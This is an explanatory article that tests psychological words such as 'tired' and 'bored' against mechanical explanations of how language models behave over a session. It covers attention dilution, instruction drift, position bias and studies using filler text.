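# Psychological words and mechanisms in explaining how language models change during a session

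## How a session works, and what words such as "tired" predict

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's behaviour often changes during a session, which is one conversation or task from the first message to the last. An instruction from the first message may stop having any effect, answers may get shorter, mistakes may become more frequent, or the model may describe a task as impossible even though it completed the same task an hour earlier. Some people explain these changes with words for human mental states, calling the model tired, bored, lazy, anxious or moody. Others explain them mechanically, by how much text the model has to process, where a fact appears in that text, what patterns the text contains, or what the model's training rewarded.

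*Quality Deteriorates as Interactions Continue*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a typical case. A user called Rex was working through a pile of PDFs with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The first 25 or so answers were great. The next ten were acceptable but had obvious mistakes. GPT-4o would write that something had not happened, Rex would paste the line from the PDF showing that it had, and the model would apologise and go back to giving good answers. Around the 35th PDF, GPT-4o replied that it could not read PDFs at all, and it kept repeating this even while quoting documentation to the contrary. After about twenty rounds, Rex opened a new project, asked a few questions there, and returned to the old one, where GPT-4o read PDFs again without trouble.

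It sounds like a person who needed a break. The first replies on the forum instead blamed the amount of text in the chat. Neither explanation fits Rex's second case well. A program had sent GPT-4o a long list of businesses, one per request, with each request about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and independent of the others. The first thousand or so answers were excellent, but then good and bad stretches alternated, as if the model kept tiring and recovering. It was just as easy to describe the model as "tired" here, although there was no session in which tiredness could build up. As Rex pointed out, a long chat could not be the cause either. Nobody in the thread explained why a break should have helped with the PDFs. Perhaps the file-reading tool had failed for a while, or going back to the project started a fresh, shorter chat.

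Such complaints have continued after GPT-4o. *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, November 2026) still lists losing track of instructions in long conversations. Researchers have begun to use psychological terms too, as in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026).

### What the model computes, and from what

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step, it takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text, and then the process repeats. The calculation uses the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and stay the same while people use the model. So apart from the random choice of tokens, only the text can differ between the first hour of a session and the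 third.

A model's context is the text it can see at a given step, and the context window is the maximum size of that context. The context usually opens with a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, counts everything towards the limit: system prompt, messages, documents, images, the results of tools such as web search, and the reply in progress. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. According to the guide, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which developers call "context rot".

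The model keeps nothing between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, a program that talks to Claude has to send the full conversation with every request. Storing intermediate results makes this cheaper without changing what is in the context. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, the program around it. A chat application is a harness that keeps the history and selects what to send. When a conversation grows too long, the harness may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a step known as compaction. The context can then differ from the text on the user's screen without the user noticing. This matters for anecdotes like Rex's, where nobody recorded what the model received.

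Because the history arrives as text, anyone can rewrite it, which is very useful for testing. Anthropic tells developers that Claude's earlier replies in a conversation need not come from Claude. A tester can add a mistake to the record, remove one, or give a fresh model a three-hour conversation that never took place. But a tester cannot forge the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, because Anthropic signs those blocks and checks the signatures.

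Waiting also has no effect on a model unless the text records it. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which the assistant had already looked something up and the user then asked about it again. Human judges decided, for different gaps in time, whether the assistant should answer from the conversation or look again, as it should for an hour-old stock price but not for the radius of the Earth. Without timestamps, the models agreed with the judges about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% on the researchers' scale. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%, so even a recorded pause has only a weak effect on what models do.

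The claim that weights stay fixed has exceptions in research. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method for updating some of a model's weights while it runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment, including proposals for a periodic "sleep" phase that moves material from the context into the weights. In such a system, unlike an ordinary one whose weights are fixed after training, something could build up outside the text over a session, and a pause could in principle matter.

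How does a model find the relevant part of a long context? Through attention, the operation by which it weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and a layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For the current token, each head scores that token and all those before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and blends information from the tokens in proportion. (A fixed sum also means that a longer context leaves less for the average token, which is where explanations of forgotten instructions usually start.)

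Batitskaia gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the line "Mary had a little lamb", then a sentence about Dad and a newspaper, then the first line again without its last word. The model gave "lamb" a probability of 85%, and one head in the twelfth layer put 98% of its weight on the "lamb" in the first sentence. Researchers call this an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of a similar one, and attends to the token that came right after it. Most heads have no role that people can name so easily. Also, 18 of this model's 24 layers use linear attention, which computes no weights for pairs of tokens, so this kind of explanation covers only part of even a small model.

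The rhyme is a small example of in-context learning, which is any change in behaviour that comes from patterns in the context while the weights stay the same. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares learning through the weights with learning through the context. In one condition, the researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then ask questions without restating the fact, so the answer has to come from the weights. In the other, they leave the original model unchanged and write the fact into the prompt next to the question. The model loses the fact when that sentence is removed. A model's own earlier replies are also part of its context, so a run of careless ones can affect its behaviour in the same way.

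What a model does with a pattern depends partly on post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence as fine-tuning on example answers, followed by one or more rounds in which the model's own answers are rewarded based on either a measure of human preference or an automatic check. The resulting habits are in the weights from the first message, but they may appear only late in a session if their cue is, say, a conversation that looks as though it should be ending. Post-training is therefore a third possible cause of a change during a session, besides the length and content of the context.

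### What the words commit a speaker to in people

Psychologists use these words to make fairly definite predictions, and they have studied fatigue experimentally for the longest. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022) describes mental fatigue as a feeling of tiredness and low energy that arises during or after prolonged mental effort. In the experiment, 83 people spent half an hour on a Stroop task, in which colour words appear in ink of another colour and a cue indicates whether to read the word or name the ink colour. On another day they watched a documentary. After each session they squeezed a handgrip for as long as they could. A score combining speed and errors worsened from 742 to 764 milliseconds between the first and last quarter of the Stroop task, and people gave up on the handgrip about 8% sooner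 after the Stroop task than after the film. Fatigue therefore grows with time on a task and carries over to a different task.

Tiredness should also lift with rest. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* treats a decline as genuine fatigue if longer breaks remove it. The evidence on rest is mixed, however. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of short breaks, found that they reduced feelings of fatigue by about a third of a standard deviation, while the effect on performance was smaller and not statistically significant. In *The effects of active recovery and meditation on perceived fatigue*, a trial that also used a half-hour Stroop task, most measures moved back towards their starting point within 15 minutes. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* describes an older experiment in which people did addition for half an hour, and a full hour of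 rest only partly undid the effects. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of sustained attention, notes that the decline does not always appear, and *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* reports that practice at a complex task can cancel it. The word "tired" therefore predicts the direction of a change in performance, but not its size or timing.

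Boredom is easy to confuse with fatigue, even in the laboratory. Mangin and colleagues' participants rated their boredom at 47 out of 100 for the Stroop task and 22 for the film. When the researchers controlled for boredom, the link between the decline on the first task and the decline on the second fell just short of statistical significance. *Psychological time as information* describes boredom as the result of monotonous or unchallenging situations that leave attention idle. Boredom pushes people to seek something different, even if it is unpleasant. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* cites experiments by Bench and Lench in which people preferred unpleasant pictures after looking at pleasant ones for several minutes, and pleasant pictures after unpleasant ones. Switching to an equally hard task should therefore relieve boredom but do little for fatigue.

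*Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* makes the standard distinction between fear, which is a reaction to an immediate danger, and anxiety, which is the anticipation of a possible one and shows in worry and avoidance. An anxious person's behaviour therefore changes before anything bad has happened, and it depends on what they expect, even when they are wrong.

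Mood is by definition the vaguest of the four. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* summarises an account in which emotions are short and have an object, whereas moods are diffuse, last longer and lack a single clear cause. *Mood and Emotions among Inmates after COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a theory by Bennett, Davidson and Niv that a mood sums up how good or bad many recent experiences were and then shifts how a person judges the next ones. For example, a man's anger at a colleague is directed at the colleague, but a bad mood can also make him dislike the film he watches that evening.

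### Turning the words into tests

The simplest test is to pause the session for an hour and then send the same message that would have come next without the pause. A tired person should do somewhat better after the break, but a model with fixed weights receives the same context either way, so any difference must come from chance or from a timestamp. We can therefore conclude without running an experiment that ordinary models don't have fatigue in the full human sense, which includes recovering with rest.

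A defender of the word "tired" could reasonably reply that, for a model, rest means clearing the context, and users do report that a new chat helps. But explanations based on the context's length or content also predict this improvement, so it supports all three equally. Useful tests change one of these factors and hold the others constant.

Suppose a tester replaces the earlier work in a long session with meaningless filler of the same length. If effort made the model's answers worse, the next ones should be good again, since filler demands no effort, but if length did, they should stay poor. Good answers would not yet prove fatigue, because the filler also removes the model's earlier mistakes, and the model may have been continuing their pattern. To test for this, the tester can keep the work but correct the mistakes in the transcript. Fatigue should then persist, because the effort is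 as great as before, whereas a model that was copying its own errors should recover.

Switching the task while leaving the old context in place separates boredom from fatigue, as it does in people. To test for anxiety, a tester can change what the text tells the model without changing the facts, for instance by saying that it has plenty of room left when it has little. This separates anxiety from an effect of length but not from a trained habit, since a model that has learned to hurry when the text mentions a limit would respond in the same way.

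"Mood" needs the most care as a term. A person's mood outlasts its cause, but the insulting message or other trigger that changed a model's behavior normally stays in the context for the rest of the session. A lasting change is therefore very weak evidence of a mood unless an unrelated task still comes out differently after that message is deleted. Even then, the model's later replies are still in the context and may carry the tone forward.

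| Word | Test on a model | Expected if the word explains the change | Expected if context length explains it | Expected if patterns in the context explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Pause, then send the same context | Answers improve | No change | No change |
| Fatigue | Clear or shorten the context | Answers improve, if clearing counts as rest | Answers improve | Answers improve if the pattern is gone |
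| Fatigue | Replace earlier work with filler of equal length | Answers improve | Answers stay poor | Answers improve if the work contained the pattern |
| Fatigue | Correct earlier mistakes, keep the length | Answers stay poor | Answers stay poor | Answers improve |
| Boredom | Switch to a new, equally hard task | Answers improve | Answers stay poor | Depends on whether the old pattern fits the new task |
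| Anxiety | Change the announced limit, keep the real one | Behaviour follows the announcement | No change | Behaviour follows the announcement |
| Mood | Delete the cause, then give an unrelated task | The colouring persists | No particular colouring at any point | Persists only as far as the remaining text carries it |

The choice of tokens is partly random, so a tester can't draw a conclusion from a single run of any of these. The tester has to repeat each version many times and compare the averages.

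"Tired" was a good description of what Rex saw. It conveys the course of the afternoon in one word, but it would have done so equally well whether the cause was the number of PDFs, the quarrel about them or a broken tool. Besides fitting what already happened, an explanation has to predict what an intervention will do, and that prediction has to be one that could prove wrong. The same requirement applies to mechanical terms. Someone who says "context rot" has named a decline that comes with length but hasn't yet said which edit would reverse it.

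*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) applies this standard to the question of what makes a chatbot's replies turn undesirable partway through a conversation. If chatbots suffered from "length-fatigue", longer conversations should raise the odds of such a turn. That prediction failed in these conversations, where the odds ratio for length was about one, which means no effect. The share of the conversation that already leaned the undesirable way had the largest effect, roughly twice that of the user's latest message. The null result counts equally against the mechanical idea that a filling context window degrades behaviour, at least for this kind of change. It leaves open whether accuracy or obedience to early instructions declines with length, and it calls for some caution because the paper also proposes a rival model.

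## Instructions that lose their hold as a conversation grows

A developer tells a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to run the tests after every change. The agent does so for the first few turns and then stops, although the instruction is still at the top of its context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes this as a failure of long sessions. Researchers call it instruction drift, which means that a model follows an early instruction less reliably as a conversation goes on. Users tend to say that the model lost focus or, if the instruction gave it a character to play, forgot who it was.

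These two descriptions lead to different predictions. Someone who has lost focus needs a reminder but could probably repeat the instruction if asked, while someone who has forgotten it could not. Neither implies anything about how fast the decline should be, or whether a long instruction should hold better than a short one.

### Two chatbots talking to each other

Much of the research goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to be very happy all the time and the other to always reply in French. To test the French speaker at round five, the researchers took the conversation up to that point, replaced the other copy's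 latest message with a fixed question about what to do in London as a tourist, and had the French speaker answer. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case using a language detector's confidence score for French.

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each with a scoring program, and averaged the results over 200 random pairs. The scores of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, fell significantly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5's scores fell less, by about 10%. LLaMA2 also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instructions. It had access only to that chatbot's messages, so this change looks more like imitation than loss of focus.

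Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. They added up the attention weights that one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, put on the system prompt, and plotted this share over 12 conversations. It dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply. They explain this with a simplified geometric model, in which the chatbot's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions set by its prompt, while the user's messages widen that range by adding new directions. They describe falling attention and drift only as co-occurring.

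Their remedy, split-softmax, is a more direct test of the link between attention and drift. It raises the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales the other weights down to match. With a power of one half, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The researchers compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Since both methods can damage a model's other abilities, they used settings that lowered scores equally on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Split-softmax did at least as well as repetition overall, though it worked better early in the conversation and worse in later turns. So putting more weight on the prompt reduced drift whether the extra weight came from arithmetic inside the model or from extra text. This supports the attention account better than the plot does, although the comparison used only five system prompts and one model.

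### Why the share shrinks

Attention dilution is the shrinking share of attention that a fixed piece of text receives as the context grows. It follows from how an attention head turns scores into weights. A token with score *z* gets a weight of *e^z* divided by the sum of *e^z* over all tokens. If all scores are equal, each of *t* tokens gets 1/*t*, and a prompt of *s* tokens gets *s*/*t*.

Real attention heads weight some tokens more than others. If each prompt token gets ten times the weight of any other token, the prompt contributes 10*s* to the sum and the remaining text contributes *t* − *s*, so the prompt's share is 10*s*/(10*s* + *t* − *s*).

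| Tokens in context | 200-token prompt, equal weights | 200-token prompt, tenfold weights | 400-token prompt, equal weights | 400-token prompt, tenfold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 40% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 17% | 4% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% | 4% |

The tenfold preference helps a lot at first, but by 100,000 tokens the 200-token prompt's share has fallen to 2%, the same as at 10,000 tokens with equal weights. To still have its 71% share at 10,000 tokens, each prompt token would need about 120 times the weight of any other token. A fixed preference can therefore only delay dilution.

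Two predictions follow from the arithmetic but not from "losing focus". The prompt's share should fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and a longer prompt should keep its influence better. With people, one might well expect longer instructions to fade faster, because they are harder to keep in mind.

Standard attention does not give all tokens equal weight, as Batitskaia's nursery rhyme showed. Li and colleagues' plot is further evidence. With equal weights, the instructions' share of attention would fall with every new token, no matter who wrote it, and the plot would have no level stretches within a reply. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless attributes drift to equal weighting. Its remedy is still sensible engineering. It stores lasting instructions separately and puts them at the front of a context rebuilt each turn, while compressing the model's old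 replies and dropping turns that have become irrelevant. This raised the scores of a system built on Mistral-7B, a small open model, by about one point out of ten over strong alternatives. But the method both shortens the context and removes old mistakes from it, so the gain is weak evidence that dilution in particular causes drift.

### What remains of a prompt inside the model

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading in a model's internal activity. The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter it formed from. Xiang gave the model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token before making its prediction. Because the later text was the same, any remaining difference had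 to come from the prompts.

Xiang proves that, for a common type of transformer and under two technical conditions, this difference shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/*t*, where *t* now counts the tokens after the prompt. More exactly, the difference is at most a constant times *P*(*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1)/*t*, for a prompt of *P* tokens and a model with *L* layers. The 1/*t* comes from dilution, and the logarithms come from what Xiang calls relay, in which later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on to the tokens after them. For trained models, the constant is so large that the bound rules out nothing at the lengths Xiang could test, so the paper's argument depends on its measurements.

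These cover small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and texts of at most about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank as *t* to the power −α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer leaves a quarter of the difference, whereas pure 1/*t* decay would leave a tenth. The prediction about prompt length was easiest to check in the first layer of untrained Pythia models, where no relay can occur, and it held up well there. Xiang fitted the dilution formula to the curves from that layer, which gave an effective prompt length of about 17 tokens for a set of short prompts and about 30 for a set that averaged 26 to 32.

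In the last layer measured of a trained Pythia model, α was nearly the same for two prompts that differed in one word (0.69) as for two unrelated sentences (0.70). By contrast, a person who loses focus would presumably remember the gist longer than a detail.

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang offset the dilution by adding the logarithm of *t*/*P* to the score of each prompt token. This multiplies the token's weight by *t*/*P*, which cancels dilution when attention is uniform. In the same Pythia model, the change cut α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer and from 0.56 to 0.11 in a middle layer. As a control, Xiang gave an equal boost to an equally long stretch of text at the start of the continuation, which lowered α in the last layer only to 0.53. The prompt boost raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 16%, compared with 10% for the control. Adjusting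 the boost separately for each head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that the fading in these networks requires dilution, and the control's smaller effect on α is good evidence for this.

Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much a prompt matters. Because of relay, a prompt can influence the next token even if no head attends to it directly. In an untrained network, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the late difference beyond the first layer. Trained models also put a lot of weight on the first token and on separators, which inflates the prompt's share of attention even though that weight carries nothing specific to the prompt. Both problems apply to Li and colleagues' plot of a single head and to the Fatigue Index in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, which uses attention to the prompt.

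The boost changed behaviour too. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. Without the boost, 31% of the samples were entirely in French, and with the boost at half strength, 94% were. In a larger version of the model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text and had the same average size, so extra attention to the instruction helped, but matching the 1/*t* law exactly didn't matter. The boost also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

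Some instructions last because the replies keep them visible. After 512 tokens of free writing, a simple classifier given only a short stretch of the output could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. Yet when the later text was held fixed, the language difference inside the model faded at nearly the same rate as a one-word change. Once a reply is in French, the model has French text to continue in the next one. An instruction that rarely applies, such as how to handle a refund request, presumably isn't reinforced this way.

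### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. If adherence followed the prompt's share of attention, it would instead keep falling, but more and more slowly. The researchers measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational tone. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing.

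Dongre and colleagues describe this as a balance between random disturbances and a pull back towards some typical level. To estimate that level, they fitted the line change = *a* + *bD*, where *D* is the current divergence and "change" is how much it changes by the next turn. If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall, and the average change is zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this level was 20.4 without added reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them.

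A negative *b* can appear without a restoring force, though. If the divergence at each turn were just random noise around a fixed average, a lower value would still usually follow a high one, and the fit would give a *b* of about −1. Without reminders, the fitted values for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level even rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. So the data show no strong upward trend in divergence, but they are not good evidence of a restoring force.

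The conversations were also short, at eight to ten turns. If the prompt had 200 tokens, each turn added 500, and every token received equal attention, the prompt's share of attention would be 29% after the first turn, 4.3% after the ninth and 3.8% after the tenth. In noisy data, the small decline over the last turns would look like a stable level.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in longer conversations. In each 28-message conversation, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated those messages on an ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped by roughly eight points between the first two ratings, then by about 2.4 points per rating,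 and was still falling at the end.

Dilution would produce a steep fall followed by a slower one, but so would many other processes. Leins and colleagues don't think their result refutes Dongre's, because the two teams measured different things. They also suggest that a shop assistant's questions repeatedly bring a simulated customer back to the goal, whereas the friend in their own conversations never restated the student's persona.

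Plain dilution fits the results of *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) less well. *SEQUOR* tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, with instructions about form such as avoiding all pronouns. When a single instruction applied throughout, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%. When a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time.

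Each new instruction brought a full recovery in accuracy. With equal attention weights that should not happen, because an instruction given at turn 41 shares the context with forty turns of other text and so starts with a tiny share of the attention. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, whereas dilution predicts a slower fall, since a few more turns hardly lengthen a context that is already long. Attention heads that favour recent text could explain the recovery, and the faster fall may come from the many earlier replies that followed other instructions. Someone who thinks the model is getting tired could also cite the faster fall, but would have to explain the full recoveries.

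### Reminders, and whether the model had forgotten

Both "losing focus" and dilution predict that reminders help, so the fact that they do can't decide between the two explanations. The size of the effect is more informative. If every token gets equal attention, repeating a 200-token prompt once in a context of 10,000 tokens raises its share from 2% to about 4%. That seems too small an increase to explain the recoveries that Canaverde and colleagues saw, so a reminder must also help by being recent.

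In Dongre and colleagues' customer simulations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder, each shown to the model for only one reply. Sending the whole persona description again slowed the decline after the second rating by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona slowed it by 22% to 27%. Sending reminders only when a monitor detected drift had no consistent advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Scores held roughly steady across stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points across stretches without one, although the stretches without one include the steep early drop.

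By far the most effective method used a separate model that read the latest ratings and messages and wrote a short instruction about which behaviours to show more or less. This slowed the decline by 87%. Part of the advantage may be that the same questionnaire guided the corrections and measured their success. Still, if the model being corrected had merely lost focus, one would expect a simple nudge to prevent most of the decline, but the nudge was the least effective of the three methods.

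Developers of agents have arrived at similar methods. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, inserts a short reminder just before the step where the model would otherwise go wrong. The reminder is a user message because early tests showed better compliance with user messages than with system messages. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that decides when to bring a fact or requirement back into the context, and reports higher success on two sets of agent tasks. *DIAL* (2026) instead steers the model at every token, so it doesn't rely on a single piece of text that gets further away. When the researchers gave an instruction only once, the steered model kept following it best over ten turns. When they repeated the written instruction every turn, adding steering still raised the score at turn ten from 1.27 to 1.62.

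Models can drift from their instructions even when they can still restate them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals under strict constraints. Over several turns, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. At the last of these checks, the restatements were about 97% accurate on average. Yet many final proposals broke or stretched a constraint that the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this happened in 8% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93% of Llama-3.3-70B's, and with GPT-5.4 as judge the rate was higher for every model. Opus classed most cases as stretches rather than outright violations.

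So "forgot" is the wrong word for these failures. "Lost focus" is more accurate, because a person absorbed in improving a plan can also recite the budget while exceeding it. The simple dilution formula doesn't explain this well, since it assumes a fixed preference for the prompt. In a real model, attention scores depend on the current token, and a request to list the constraints probably directs far more attention to them than a request for another component does.

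The type of request also affected adherence more than the number of turns did. Requests for improvements lowered adherence by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale compared with the same number of turns in which the user only wrote "Continue." Controlling for the length of the final proposal did not change this. Subject matter can also have an effect, as in the work on drift with vulnerable users that *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises.

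Only dilution predicts that longer prompts will hold better. Xiang found this in the internal activity of small networks, but Kruthof's results don't support it in behaviour. The length of the brief did not predict how much adherence fell, and under pressure the proposals from longer briefs moved further from the original research question. However, the longer briefs may simply have been harder. A fairer test would pad one instruction to several lengths without changing its requirements and measure how long the same model follows it.

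## Long inputs and the 2026 claim of "cognitive fatigue"

In a long context, models follow early instructions less reliably. They also overlook facts in documents and fail at problems they would solve in a short prompt. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents with 32,000 tokens in the context and again with 128,000. The median loss in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, and only one model lost no accuracy.

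A longer context puts more facts far from its beginning and end, and it usually contains more passages that resemble the right one. Either could cause this pattern, which resembles fatigue in a human reader. Fatigue differs from these causes, and from length itself, because it should depend on how much work the model has done. Researchers have tested most of these possibilities separately.

### Lost in the middle

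The best-known result on long inputs is a position effect. How well a model uses a piece of information depends on where it appears in the context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it, so they were easy to mistake for the right one. The researchers varied where the right passage appeared in the list.

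Given 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage with the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. Without any passages, the model answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied much less with the passage's position, from 55.9% to 60.1%.

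Liu and colleagues point to a similar curve in psychological research on memory, the serial-position effect, in which people who recall a list remember the first and last items best. Fatigue doesn't fit this shape, because a tiring reader would take in the last passages worst, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo used the last one better than the tenth. The amount of reading was also the same in every arrangement, and the model had all the text before it wrote its first word.

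Later explanations trace the U to how models are built and trained. In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that training on tasks that require information from far back favors the beginning, training on tasks that depend on recent text favors the end, and training on both produces the U. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the shape follows from the architecture and exists before training starts. Its measurements show how strongly each position influences a small model's output during the first 100 training steps, not how accurate the model is. In both explanations, the model has the bias before a session begins.

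Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage design with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and found a shallower U. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 500 questions per position, a gap of two points could be chance, although most of the curves still had a faint U. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic, and models that reasoned before answering had flatter curves than those that didn't. The comparison with 2023 slightly favors the new models, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 passages at random, which makes the right one easier to spot. But the older models still produced a U when Liu and colleagues tried random passages.

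A 3,000-token input is short by current standards. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured length as a share of each model's context window. In six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the U-shaped pattern was strongest when the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded, and accuracy depended mostly on how close the information was to the end. A fact from the first message can thus go from one of the best positions to the worst as a session grows, and a user would probably say that the model had forgotten it.

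Position doesn't always matter. In lists of up to ten instructions, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether models followed it. Veseli and colleagues found that, in cases where a model had found the relevant fact, the fact's position made little difference to the reasoning that followed. But input length may still matter after a model has found everything it needs.

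### Filler that demands no work

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by inserting up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts of a short problem and the question that followed. The problems included school maths, MMLU questions, programming tasks and sums of three numbers from a list of fifty. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%.

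An essay might tire or at least distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank spaces, which have no content. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's score on the sums still fell by 48%, and that of Mistral-7B, another small open model, fell by 30% on school maths. When the blanks came before the facts, so that the question directly followed the facts, Llama's score still fell by up to 20%. In one example, a model wrote that *x2* equals 100 and three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of *x2*.

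The commercial models were steadier. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. The exception was a Claude model that dropped from 82% to about 15% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably failing to choose an option, perhaps because it treated the question as incomplete. The published figures for Claude on the sums and on programming are identical, which looks like a copying error. This part of the evidence therefore needs some caution.

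In the last version of the experiment, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The filler then affected only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the input. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21 points on MMLU and 50 on programming.

This is hard to reconcile with fatigue, since blanks take no effort to read. A defender of the fatigue account could answer that reading blanks is work too, because a model runs the same calculation for a blank as for a word. But then "work" means only the number of tokens, and we can't predict anything from fatigue that we couldn't already predict from length.

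In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) repeated the masking experiment without even that work, by deleting the filler and letting the position numbers skip ahead. Liu had first checked on a Llama model that this had the same effect as masking. With 7,500 or more skipped positions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points on MMLU. The model had processed nothing extra, so fatigue from extra work can't explain the drop.

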